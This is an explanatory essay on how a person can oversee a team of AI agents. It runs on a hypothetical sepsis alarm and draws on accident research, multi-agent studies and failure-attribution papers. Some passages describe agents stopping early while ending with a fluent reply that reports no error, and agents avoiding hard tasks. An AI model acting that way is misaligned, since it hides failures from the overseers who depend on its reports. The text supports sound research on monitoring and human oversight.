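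In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad, and gas got past a primary O-ring and reached the second one. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected the O-rings, but the work had low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. A year later, the forecast was even colder. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching, but they had no test results to support them, and their managers overruled them.

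NASA's formal procedure for catching such mistakes, the Flight Readiness Review, had four levels, and participants were supposed to challenge one another's conclusions. But reviewers at the upper levels depended on the project groups for their data and analysis, so they approved what the lower levels had already decided. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone at NASA knew that the rings eroded, but the way the organisation passed on information kept its overseers from seeing how serious the erosion was. They believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules.

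Looking at all the flights together would have helped more than another level of review, because the pattern wasn't visible in any single flight. When the Rogers Commission compared them, it found heat damage to O-rings on only three of the 20 flights launched at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above, but on all four launched at 63 degrees or below. Challenger launched at 36 degrees.

In 2003, a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says of both disasters, "Taken one at a time, each decision seemed correct." *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing this sentence, so it supports her theory less strongly than it appears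 to.

The Rogers Commission put more of the blame on managers, who had played down the problem in briefings and failed to pass warnings upward. Vaughan's account better explains why NASA kept flying for more than four years after the first erosion. It is less convincing about the evening before the launch, when the engineers who knew the joint best objected. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion.

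A person who approves an agent's requests one by one could drift in the same way. If the administrator lets the cleaning program discard one kind of odd reading, a slightly broader exception next week will look much like the one she already approved. She would do better to occasionally review everything the program now discards.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Both organisations had many reviewers, which can itself weaken a review because each person may leave a problem to the others. Psychologists call this tendency diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in a 1968 experiment with students at New York University.

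Darley and Latané put students alone in separate rooms to talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear him, 85 percent went to find someone before the seizure ended, about two minutes after it began. That fell to 62 percent with one other supposed listener and 31 percent with four. The students who stayed put were not indifferent. When the experimenter came in, many were trembling and asked whether the victim was all right.

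Suppose that five real listeners had each acted independently, with a 31 percent chance of helping. The chance that at least one would help is

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84,

or about the same as with a single listener who believed that everything depended on him. Four extra people would have added nothing. The groups were small, with only 13 students in the largest imagined group and 13 in the condition where the student was the only listener, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

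Later research has confirmed the effect but found limits to it. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because danger makes the need for help clear. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. This was more likely when more bystanders were present, so a victim may be better off in a crowd even if each person there is less likely to help.

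A reviewer reading a safety document doesn't face a visible emergency. In a 2000 study closer to that situation, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report problems. Pairs missed as many of those problems as people working alone. This is a reason to doubt that a second approver makes an AI team's work much safer, whether or not AI agents leave problems to one another.

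Diffusion of responsibility probably explains only part of what went wrong at Boeing and NASA. The investigators did not measure it, and many of the reviewers lacked information rather than the will to act. Feeling solely responsible would not have given them the information in documents they never received.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its components. An engineer can test whether a valve opens when it should, but can't tell from the valve whether the chemical plant is safe, because that depends on what else is happening when the valve opens. Leveson therefore distinguishes safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system can be unsafe even when all its components are reliable.

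Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The spacecraft was meant to fire its engines during the descent and shut them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. According to the most likely explanation, the legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded high above the surface, as legs of that design normally did, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The legs had worked and the software had followed its specification, but the people who wrote the specification had not allowed for the false signal.

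Testing the legs and the software more thoroughly against their specifications would not have revealed the problem. Leveson recommends starting from the losses that people want to prevent and working downward. For the sepsis alarm, one such loss is the death of a patient whom the alarm rated as healthy. Working down from that loss to the missing readings, the administrator could derive a single requirement that the cleaning program mark each reading it discards and the scoring program never treat a marked reading as reassuring. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly proposed evaluating every change to an aircraft by its effect on the whole plane, including its crew.

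Like a rule set in advance, this method covers only dangers that someone thinks of. But it directs attention to the connections between pieces, which is useful because checking each piece amounts to checking the whole only if those connections meet certain conditions.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any method could find all the dangerous combinations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two features. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, where one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

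His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated that it was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators, misled about how much water the reactor held, cut back the emergency cooling.

Perrow thought that no organisation could manage such a plant well. Unforeseen interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central rules because there is no time to think, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Extra safety devices help less than expected, because they add parts that can interact. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing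 the fence, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for pilots to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway.

Perrow's theory of normal accidents is hard to test because researchers have not agreed how to measure complexity or coupling, and people are tempted to call a system complex after it has failed. The theory also covers fewer disasters than people often think. Perrow did not count the Challenger disaster as a normal accident, because engineers had foreseen the danger and managers overruled them.

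Coupling is the more useful of his two features for someone supervising AI agents, because she can often change it. She can make the agents wait for her approval, and she can also run the new alarm alongside the old one for a month, so that an unexpected interaction has time to appear before a patient depends on the result.

### Owners, interfaces and the right to stop

Some organisations run dangerous and complicated systems for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley began studying several of them, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they called high-reliability organisations. They found that officers on a carrier command by rank in routine work, but in a crisis whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can halt landings. In one often-told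 case, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor's superiors commended him at a ceremony.

The studies of aircraft carriers directly challenged Perrow, since carriers appeared to combine central rules with freedom to improvise. But the researchers chose organisations with good records and described their habits, without comparing them with organisations that had the same habits and failed, so we can't tell from the studies which habits mattered. Sagan found close calls in the organisations that handled American nuclear weapons, even though those organisations also had an excellent record. Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that carriers and air traffic control are less tightly coupled than they look. Air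 traffic controllers, for example, keep planes far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake.

Systems engineers add two remedies to the right to stop. They make one party responsible for the whole, and they specify the interfaces by defining what each piece passes to the next and how to interpret it. Writing down what a missing reading stood for would have prevented the sepsis fault. Someone also has to check that each piece follows the specification. NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in 1999 because one program reported thruster force in imperial units and another expected metric ones. The interface specification required metric units, but nobody had checked that the first program complied.

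The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has the most impressive record. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It created SUBSAFE after the last of them, the Thresher, sank with 129 people aboard. The programme certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface. A manager responsible for cost and schedule may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted, and inspectors require written evidence that the work was done. Since then the Navy has lost one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which the programme had not certified. Submarines, training and missions also changed after 1963, so the improvement can't all be credited to SUBSAFE, but it is hard to explain without the programme.

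There is better data from surgery on a milder form of the right to stop. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires the team to pause before the first cut, confirm what they are about to do, and raise any concerns. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients when eight hospitals around the world introduced it. But David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists, a drop that could have been due to chance. One possible reason for the weaker result is that staff can tick the boxes without having the conversation.

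Putting one person in charge of the whole has a similar weakness. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how new functions would work together in the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that these pilots had good enough information, because the descriptions and safety analyses were so scattered, though it did not object to relying on pilots for this. The administrator is similarly responsible for the whole alarm, but everything she knows about it comes from eight reports, one for each program.

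## How are teams of AI agents organised, and what does the person in charge see?

An agent team can keep an almost complete record of its work because software can log every message and every change to a file. The administrator's eight reports are short because agents summarised that record several times before anything reached her. What she misses depends on how the team is organised and on when it asks for her attention.

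### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team that answers research questions. A lead agent makes a plan and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back to it. The sepsis team has the same structure, so it would run in much the same way.

The run begins with the goal, a page of instructions from the administrator. The log stores the page word for word, but not what she took for granted when she wrote it. As a former nurse, she finds it obvious that the alarm should catch collapsing blood pressure, among other things. If she left that out, the agents have to guess how much it matters to her.

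The coordinator then makes a plan. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This preserves the plan, but the agent's reasons for choosing it may be cut off. The administrator sees the plan only if somebody designed the system to show it to her.

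Next, the coordinator writes instructions for each worker. Anthropic found that short instructions caused problems. When its coordinator asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The coordinator's instructions are among the most useful documents a supervisor could read, because they show how it divided the job. In the sepsis team, they would fill a few pages of the log but would not appear in the final reports.

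Each worker starts with a fresh context that contains its own instructions and materials. This lets the team handle far more text than one agent could, and keeps each worker on its task. It also means the cleaning agent never sees the scoring agent's reasoning. The two decisions that made the alarm dangerous are in separate transcripts, and neither decision looks odd on its own.

When a worker finishes, it sends the coordinator a short message, or closes a ticket on a shared task list, and leaves the work itself in a shared folder. Anthropic's subagents can save long results as files and send back only a reference, so that retelling doesn't distort the details. But as Fountain City's *Anthropic's Multi-Agent Blueprint* points out, the coordinator then doesn't reread every detail. The cleaning agent's message might be "Removed implausible values, all tests pass," while the rule that defines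 "implausible" is in the file.

The coordinator now assembles the pieces and checks that they run together, which they do because the scoring program accepts missing readings. It then writes the reports. Suppose each of the eight workers produced a 20,000-word transcript and a 200-word closing message, and the coordinator cut each message to 50 words. The log holds 160,000 words of the workers' transcripts, the coordinator read 1,600 words of messages, and the administrator gets 400 words. The omitted details are still in the log, but she would need to know what to search for to find them.

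### Hubs, layers and flat groups

In Anthropic's system, everything passes through one coordinator. On the company's own research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. According to the summary in *Anthropic Context Engineering*, such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and on a web-browsing test the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from doing more work rather than from dividing it well. Anthropic warned that teams were a poor fit for jobs whose parts depend heavily on one another, such as most coding, and the sepsis alarm is one of those jobs.

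*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, ran hundreds of agents on a single project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, which they locked so that no two would take the same task. Agents held the locks too long, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. ZenML, a software company that catalogues such projects, also notes that the agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. That resembles diffusion of responsibility, though the agents may instead have been avoiding tasks they were likely to fail.

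Cursor then gave the agents different jobs. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completed a task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the project was finished. In January 2026 the company announced that agents organised this way had built a web browser, writing more than a million lines of code in a week without human help. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's follow-up post, reports that a single agent had failed at the job and that a later version of the system ran thousands of agents in parallel.

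Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, called the system's output buggy and incomplete, and one of Cursor's engineers said he wouldn't delete Chrome for it. The result was still remarkable. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, recalled predicting that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029.

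A browser suits this kind of experiment because anyone can open a web page in it and compare the result with Chrome's. That comparison won't reveal a security hole, and reading the code isn't realistic because a million lines, at 500 lines an hour, would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

Adding layers of planners lets a team grow, but each layer also adds a summary between the workers and the supervisor. Suppose each summary keeps 80 percent of the important caveats. If the workers report to a single coordinator, which reports to the supervisor, 64 percent of the caveats reach her. With a layer of sub-planners between the workers and the coordinator, about 51 percent do. A flat group avoids these extra summaries, but the supervisor then has no single place to look and no agent to ask about the team's work as a whole.

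### When do teams beat a single agent?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The study tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and total computation budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computation. Average performance was similar, except for teams whose agents had no contact with each other.

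| Structure | How the agents communicate | Tasks completed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No communication needed | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Not at all; the system joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Centralised | Through a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | Directly with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | Through a coordinator, with some direct contact | 45.2% | 44.3 |

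The results behind these averages varied widely by task. In financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulation and operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent agents did 70 percent worse. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

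Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks alone. This finding held up better than their others under stricter statistical tests. They used models from 2025, so today's models would exceed that threshold on many of the same tasks. A supervisor should therefore ask whether the job needs a team, since a single agent leaves one transcript instead of nine.

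The paper's figures on how errors spread are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text of the transcripts. By this measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures do not count wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, which is about 1.2 times as many failures. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. A coordinator that checks the workers' answers therefore helps, but far less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

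Coordinators were especially good at preventing omissions. Single agents overlooked something they had already established in roughly 16 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the task, compared with 8.3 percent for centralised teams. This is encouraging for the administrator, because the sepsis fault was partly an omission. But a coordinator can catch an omission only if it receives the relevant fact, and in the sepsis team the fact stayed in a file.

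In one experiment close to the administrator's own position, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in teams that searched the web. With each of the three companies' models, centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak coordinator than with weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, strong workers even did better under a weak coordinator than under a strong one. A capable team can evidently still do well under a less capable coordinator. But in a wider set of mixed teams, centralised ones scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. The experiment measured whether teams finished their task, not whether a weak coordinator would have noticed bad work.

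### How teams fail

The best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Mert Cemri and colleagues read transcripts from several popular systems and identified 14 types of failure in three classes. People who applied the categories independently agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The collection has since grown to more than 1,600 transcripts.

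The first class covers poor specification and design. Agents ignore the task's requirements, step outside their roles, repeat steps, or don't know when to stop. The second class covers failures between agents, such as when one withholds information, ignores what another has told it, or fails to ask about something unclear. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in charge of a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell the agent directing it. The directing agent didn't ask, and the login kept failing. The third class is poor verification. For instance, a team that wrote a chess program checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

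*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes that breakdowns in coordination and flaws in a system's design do as much harm as the mistakes of individual models. If so, better models alone won't remove the problem. The sepsis fault belongs to all three classes, since the specifications didn't mention discarded readings, the two agents never discussed them, and the tests didn't cover them. The classes are useful to a supervisor mainly as a list of places to look. Repeated steps are easy to spot in a log, but withheld information doesn't appear in the messages, so to find it she would have to compare what one agent knew with what it passed on.

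### Finding the agent and the step

If the alarm failed, could the administrator find out what went wrong from the complete log? Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams. For each run they looked for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

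Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs by hand. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a run, although the longest log had only 130 steps. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels. They sometimes had to revisit the websites an agent had used and check whether the agent had missed information or the information wasn't there.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to AI models, mainly GPT-4o. The models were best at finding the responsible agent when they read the whole log at once, and they named the right one 53.5 percent of the time. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but the models found it only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with nearly 12 percent for picking steps at random. On the longest logs, they almost never found the decisive step.

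A model that names the right agent can also seem to understand the failure better than it does. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that, on the hand-built team in this collection, GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60 percent of runs but the right step in 7 percent. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason, so a supervisor who followed its advice and rewrote that agent's instructions might well change the wrong thing.

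A fuller record makes it easier to find which agent caused a failure and at which step. The logs that Zhang and colleagues used contained what each agent produced, but not everything it had read beforehand. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded both for 220 failed runs. With only the outputs, their method found 54 percent of the responsible agents and 17 percent of the decisive steps. With the full record, it found 66 and 30 percent, and rerunning parts of the job to test each suspicion raised the figure for steps to 33 percent. These figures are all for an investigator who knows the right answer to the task. When the investigator didn't know it, the method found 59 percent of agents and 26 percent of steps with the full record.

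In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues reported the best results so far on finding the faulty steps in the original collection, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method works backward from the wrong answer, tracing which agent used whose information, and then looks for the correction that would have saved the run. It found 74 percent of the agents at fault and 33 percent of the faulty steps in the hand-built team, and 67 and 50 percent in automatically assembled teams, whose logs had at most ten steps. They used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the strongest current models may do better, although three recent open-weight models did worse with the same method. Teams remain harder to diagnose than single agents, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), another October paper, left out of its test because it treats that problem as nearly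 solved.

The sepsis fault shows a deeper problem with looking for a single decisive step. The administrator could repair the alarm by changing either the cleaning rule or the scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues' definition assigns the failure to the cleaning agent if it finished first, even though the two rules caused the failure together. Chen and colleagues instead assign the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. Here that would be the coordinator, if someone had told it to check how the agents' work fit together.

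Other failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed runs by single agents handling customer service for airlines and shops. They could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them. In the others, the agent usually stopped too soon, so by convention they marked the point where it gave up, at the end of the run. As a result, always picking the last step scored between 67 and 96 percent on their data without using anything else about the run. The same rule did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed step, so a high attribution score can be weak evidence that a method finds decisive steps.

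A complete record is still useful, though the supervisor shouldn't expect it to explain each failure. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were more reliable across many runs than on a single run, and correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. The administrator could use these methods to learn which worker most often needs better instructions. She should make sure the log includes what each agent read as well as what it wrote, and she needs a tool for searching it. According to *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), people who debug agents use viewers that let them filter the steps and expand the ones that look relevant, rather than reading raw logs from top to bottom.

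### Where the person stands

All these methods start from a failure that somebody has already noticed. Whether the administrator notices one depends partly on when the software involves her. Microsoft's AutoGen, a toolkit for building agent teams, let builders choose whether to consult a person at every turn, only at the end, or never. LangGraph, another toolkit, can pause a run at any step the builder marks and wait for an answer. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a mode in which it must present a plan before it changes any files. *CatchBench* (2026) distinguishes between catching a failure before, during and after a run, and what a person can usefully do differs at each stage.

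She can approve the plan before the run, when it is short and takes almost no effort to change. In the two systems with fixed designs that Chen and colleagues studied, decisive errors clustered in the early steps, where the system plans and assigns the work. In one of them, Magentic-One, early errors were also the hardest to trace afterwards. The method located 8 percent of them, compared with 52 percent of late ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of about 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan. So an hour spent reviewing the plan is probably more useful than one spent on the log. The administrator might notice, for example, that the plan doesn't cover missing readings. But she can't review choices that nobody has made yet, and the cleaning agent decided which readings to discard only after it had started work.

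During the run, she can approve individual actions. This works best for actions that are plainly risky or hard to undo, such as deleting patient records or sending data outside the hospital. It does little to help her catch the sepsis fault, because adding a line to a cleaning program is an ordinary edit. Requests also arrive separately, so she would see the cleaning rule and the scoring rule hours apart, with dozens of other requests in between.

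She can also watch and interrupt. A person watching would probably have stopped one of Anthropic's early failures, in which the lead agent started 50 subagents to answer a simple question. Even someone who can't judge the work can see repeated steps and runaway costs. But many failures have no such obvious signs. When the customer-service agents that Naagarajan and Streif studied failed, they typically stopped early, reported no error and ended with a fluent reply. An AI model asked to judge the runs called 99 percent of them failures, so its verdicts were no help in telling failed runs from successful ones. A detector based on the agent's internal activity did better, rating a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 79 percent of the time. Most of its alarms would still be false when failures are rare, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs a person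 should read first.

After the run, she can review the final result. This is her first chance to see how the whole alarm behaves, but it is also when she depends most on the coordinator's account. Teaching slides from UT Austin advise programmers to have a fresh agent review changed code without seeing the explanation from the agent that wrote it. The administrator could likewise test the result before reading the eight reports, for example by entering a made-up patient whose blood pressure has collapsed and seeing what score the alarm gives.

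The administrator could also usefully step in after the workers finish and before the coordinator assembles their programs. She could require each worker to list what its program discards, what it assumes about the data it receives, and what a blank means in the data it passes on. She could read eight ten-line lists in a few minutes, and she would see the cleaning rule and the scoring rule together.

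## When does checking every piece amount to checking the whole?

If each worker lists what its program assumes, discards and passes on, the administrator can compare eight programs without reading any of them. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly when this kind of comparison is enough. It works for some properties of a system but not others, and it can fail badly when whoever is being reviewed decides how to divide the work.

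### Splitting a question until anyone can judge it

The optimistic case starts from an idea called factored cognition. In *Factored Cognition*, a project page, the research organisation Ought asks whether people can solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture". In 15 minutes at a computer, you could look up a fact or do a calculation, but you couldn't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Suppose you could pass parts of your question to helpers who also had 15 minutes each, and they could pass parts of theirs to further helpers. If everyone asked four questions and the helpers went five levels deep, 1,365 people would put in about 341 hours of work, with no one working more than 15 minutes.

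Iterated amplification, a 2018 scheme by Christiano and colleagues, replaces the helpers with an AI model and repeatedly trains it on the answers that a person assembles with its help. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explained that the first model imitates a person doing small tasks, and the next imitates a person who can hand tasks to the first. After enough rounds, a single model should give the answers that an enormous tree of people handing down tasks would have given. In a 2018 talk, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought hoped that this would let supervision always stay a step ahead of the system it supervises.

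If that worked, the capability gap would matter much less, because nobody would have to judge anything bigger than a 15-minute question. But the argument depends on four assumptions.

Every piece has to be small enough for the judge to check. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments, Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that much of what a model knows can be justified by a long argument, each step of which a person could follow. But models also learn by generalising from data, and what they learn that way may not break into steps. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may be right without being able to say why, and the same could be true of the scoring program.

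The original question has to be split so that correct answers to the pieces settle it. The coordinator's eight specifications don't meet this condition, because programs can satisfy all eight and still miss dying patients. Whoever combines the answers has to do so reliably, although she sees only the answers, not the work behind them. Finally, small errors must not accumulate.

### How small errors add up

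Suppose an argument has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that the reviewer misses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or about 39 percent. To bring it below 5 percent, the reviewer would have to get the error rate for each step down to about 0.1 percent.

The same thing happens with the alarm. Suppose a later version passes patients through eight filters in sequence, each meant to drop people who are well. If every filter keeps 98 percent of the sepsis patients who reach it, the share who get through all eight is

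0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85.

The administrator asked for 95 percent. If the coordinator had copied that target into each filter's specification, the result could have been even worse, because eight filters that each keep 95 percent of patients together keep only 66 percent.

The solution is to work backward from the requirement for the whole alarm. The eighth root of 0.95 is about 0.994, so the alarm meets its target if every filter keeps at least 99.4 percent. A reviewer can then judge each filter against that figure without considering the other seven.

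Splitting the alarm into filters makes each part easier to understand but harder to test, because each filter has to meet a stricter standard than the whole alarm. Suppose the administrator tests on past sepsis patients and accepts no misses. She needs 59 patients to be 95 percent confident that the whole alarm catches at least 95 percent of cases. To be equally confident that a single filter keeps at least 99.4 percent of them, she needs about 500.

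The figure of 85 percent assumes that the filters' errors are independent, but it is close to the worst case. Suppose each of the eight filters, tested alone, drops 2 percent of sepsis patients. The alarm then loses between 2 percent of them, if every filter drops the same patients, and 16 percent, if every filter drops different ones, so it keeps at least 84 percent. For the 50 steps, the chance of an error could be anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, depending on how much the errors coincide. An administrator who knows nothing about the overlap can divide her permitted loss of 5 percent by eight, which allows each filter to lose 0.625 percent. Each filter must then again keep about 99.4 percent of sepsis patients, and this stricter standard holds the total loss to 5 percent however the errors overlap.

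Independence matters far more when she relies on one check to catch what another missed. Two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of faults will together miss 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same faults, as two copies of one model might.

The calculation also assumes that each filter performs as well in the finished alarm as it did in its own test. A scoring program might keep 99.4 percent of patients whose readings are complete, but do much worse once the cleaning program has removed the most alarming readings. Raising the target to 99.9 percent wouldn't help, because the test would still use complete readings.

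### Contracts between programs

Software engineers deal with this problem through assume-guarantee reasoning. They give each component a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs, and what it guarantees about its outputs if the assumption holds. In the usual notation, ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G whenever A is true. Contracts can be chained:

if ⟨A⟩ C₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ C₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨A⟩ C₁ then C₂ ⟨G⟩.

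In the sepsis team, the cleaning program guarantees that it passes on only plausible values and leaves a blank in place of any value it discards. The scoring program guarantees a high score for any patient in collapse, but only if a blank means staff saw no need to take a reading. Because a blank can also mean that the cleaning program discarded a reading, the two guarantees together don't ensure that every patient in collapse gets a high score. The administrator could find this gap by comparing the sentence that states the cleaning program's guarantee with the one that states the scoring program's assumption.

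Contracts also reduce the number of comparisons, because eight programs in a line form 28 pairs but have only seven connections. She doesn't need to check separately for faults that involve three programs at once, because each contract covers every input that satisfies its assumption, whatever combination of earlier programs produced it.

For properties of this kind, checking every piece amounts to checking the whole if each piece fulfils its contract, each guarantee supplies what the next piece assumes, and the final guarantee implies what the supervisor wanted. The last condition is easy to neglect because only the supervisor can say what she wanted.

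When two programs feed each other, checking each one separately can miss a failure in both. Suppose the cleaning program handles odd readings properly as long as the scoring program does, and the scoring program does so as long as the cleaning program does. Both contracts are true even if both programs handle odd readings badly. To rule this out, engineers make both programs start in a good state, and require each to behave well at every moment if the other has behaved well up to the moment before. Both programs then continue to behave well from one moment to the next.

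Writing good contracts is hard work. *You assume, we guarantee* describes how researchers applied the method to large verification problems, hoping for quick solutions, and found that success depended on building suitable abstractions. These are simplified models that stand in for the rest of the system while someone checks one component.

The ten-line lists that the administrator could request are an informal kind of contract, and they contain only the assumptions a worker noticed making. A formal proof can expose assumptions the worker missed. Nobody can prove that the scoring program gives every patient in collapse a high score, because for some patterns of blanks it doesn't. To complete the proof, someone has to write down the assumption about what a blank means.

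### When safe pieces make an unsafe whole

A whole can lack a property that each of its pieces has. Suppose two hospitals each publish patient records for research, with the names removed. A 43-year-old woman was treated for the same illness at both. In each release, four records match her age group and postcode, so nobody can tell from that release alone which is hers. The four diagnoses in the first release are asthma, diabetes, sepsis and HIV. In the second they are gout, migraine, a broken hip and HIV. A colleague who knows that she went to both hospitals can pick out her record in each, because HIV is the only diagnosis in both groups. Neither hospital could have found this problem by examining only its own release.

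Governments have the same difficulty with secrets. Anderson notes in *Security Engineering* that an intelligence agency might be willing to declassify any single satellite photo, but the whole collection would reveal what its satellites can do and what it has been watching.

There is a kind of privacy that behaves better. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed the definition now known as differential privacy. A hospital that uses it adds random noise to the statistics it publishes, so that any result is nearly as likely with a given patient's record as without it. Formally, a publishing method M has a privacy loss of at most ε if

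Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of results S and any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. With ε at 0.1, including the woman's record can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely. If both hospitals publish at 0.1 and each uses fresh noise, their combined loss is at most 0.2, or about 22 percent. Because the losses add, a regulator could set a total and divide it among hospitals, much as the administrator divided her 5 percent among eight filters.

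Computer systems often protect a secret by ensuring that what outsiders see is consistent with many possible secrets. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens when secure systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a simple example. A machine can receive secret messages and send its own at any time. When it stops, it publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages sent and received was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about what came in, because the machine could always have sent one more message and changed the answer.

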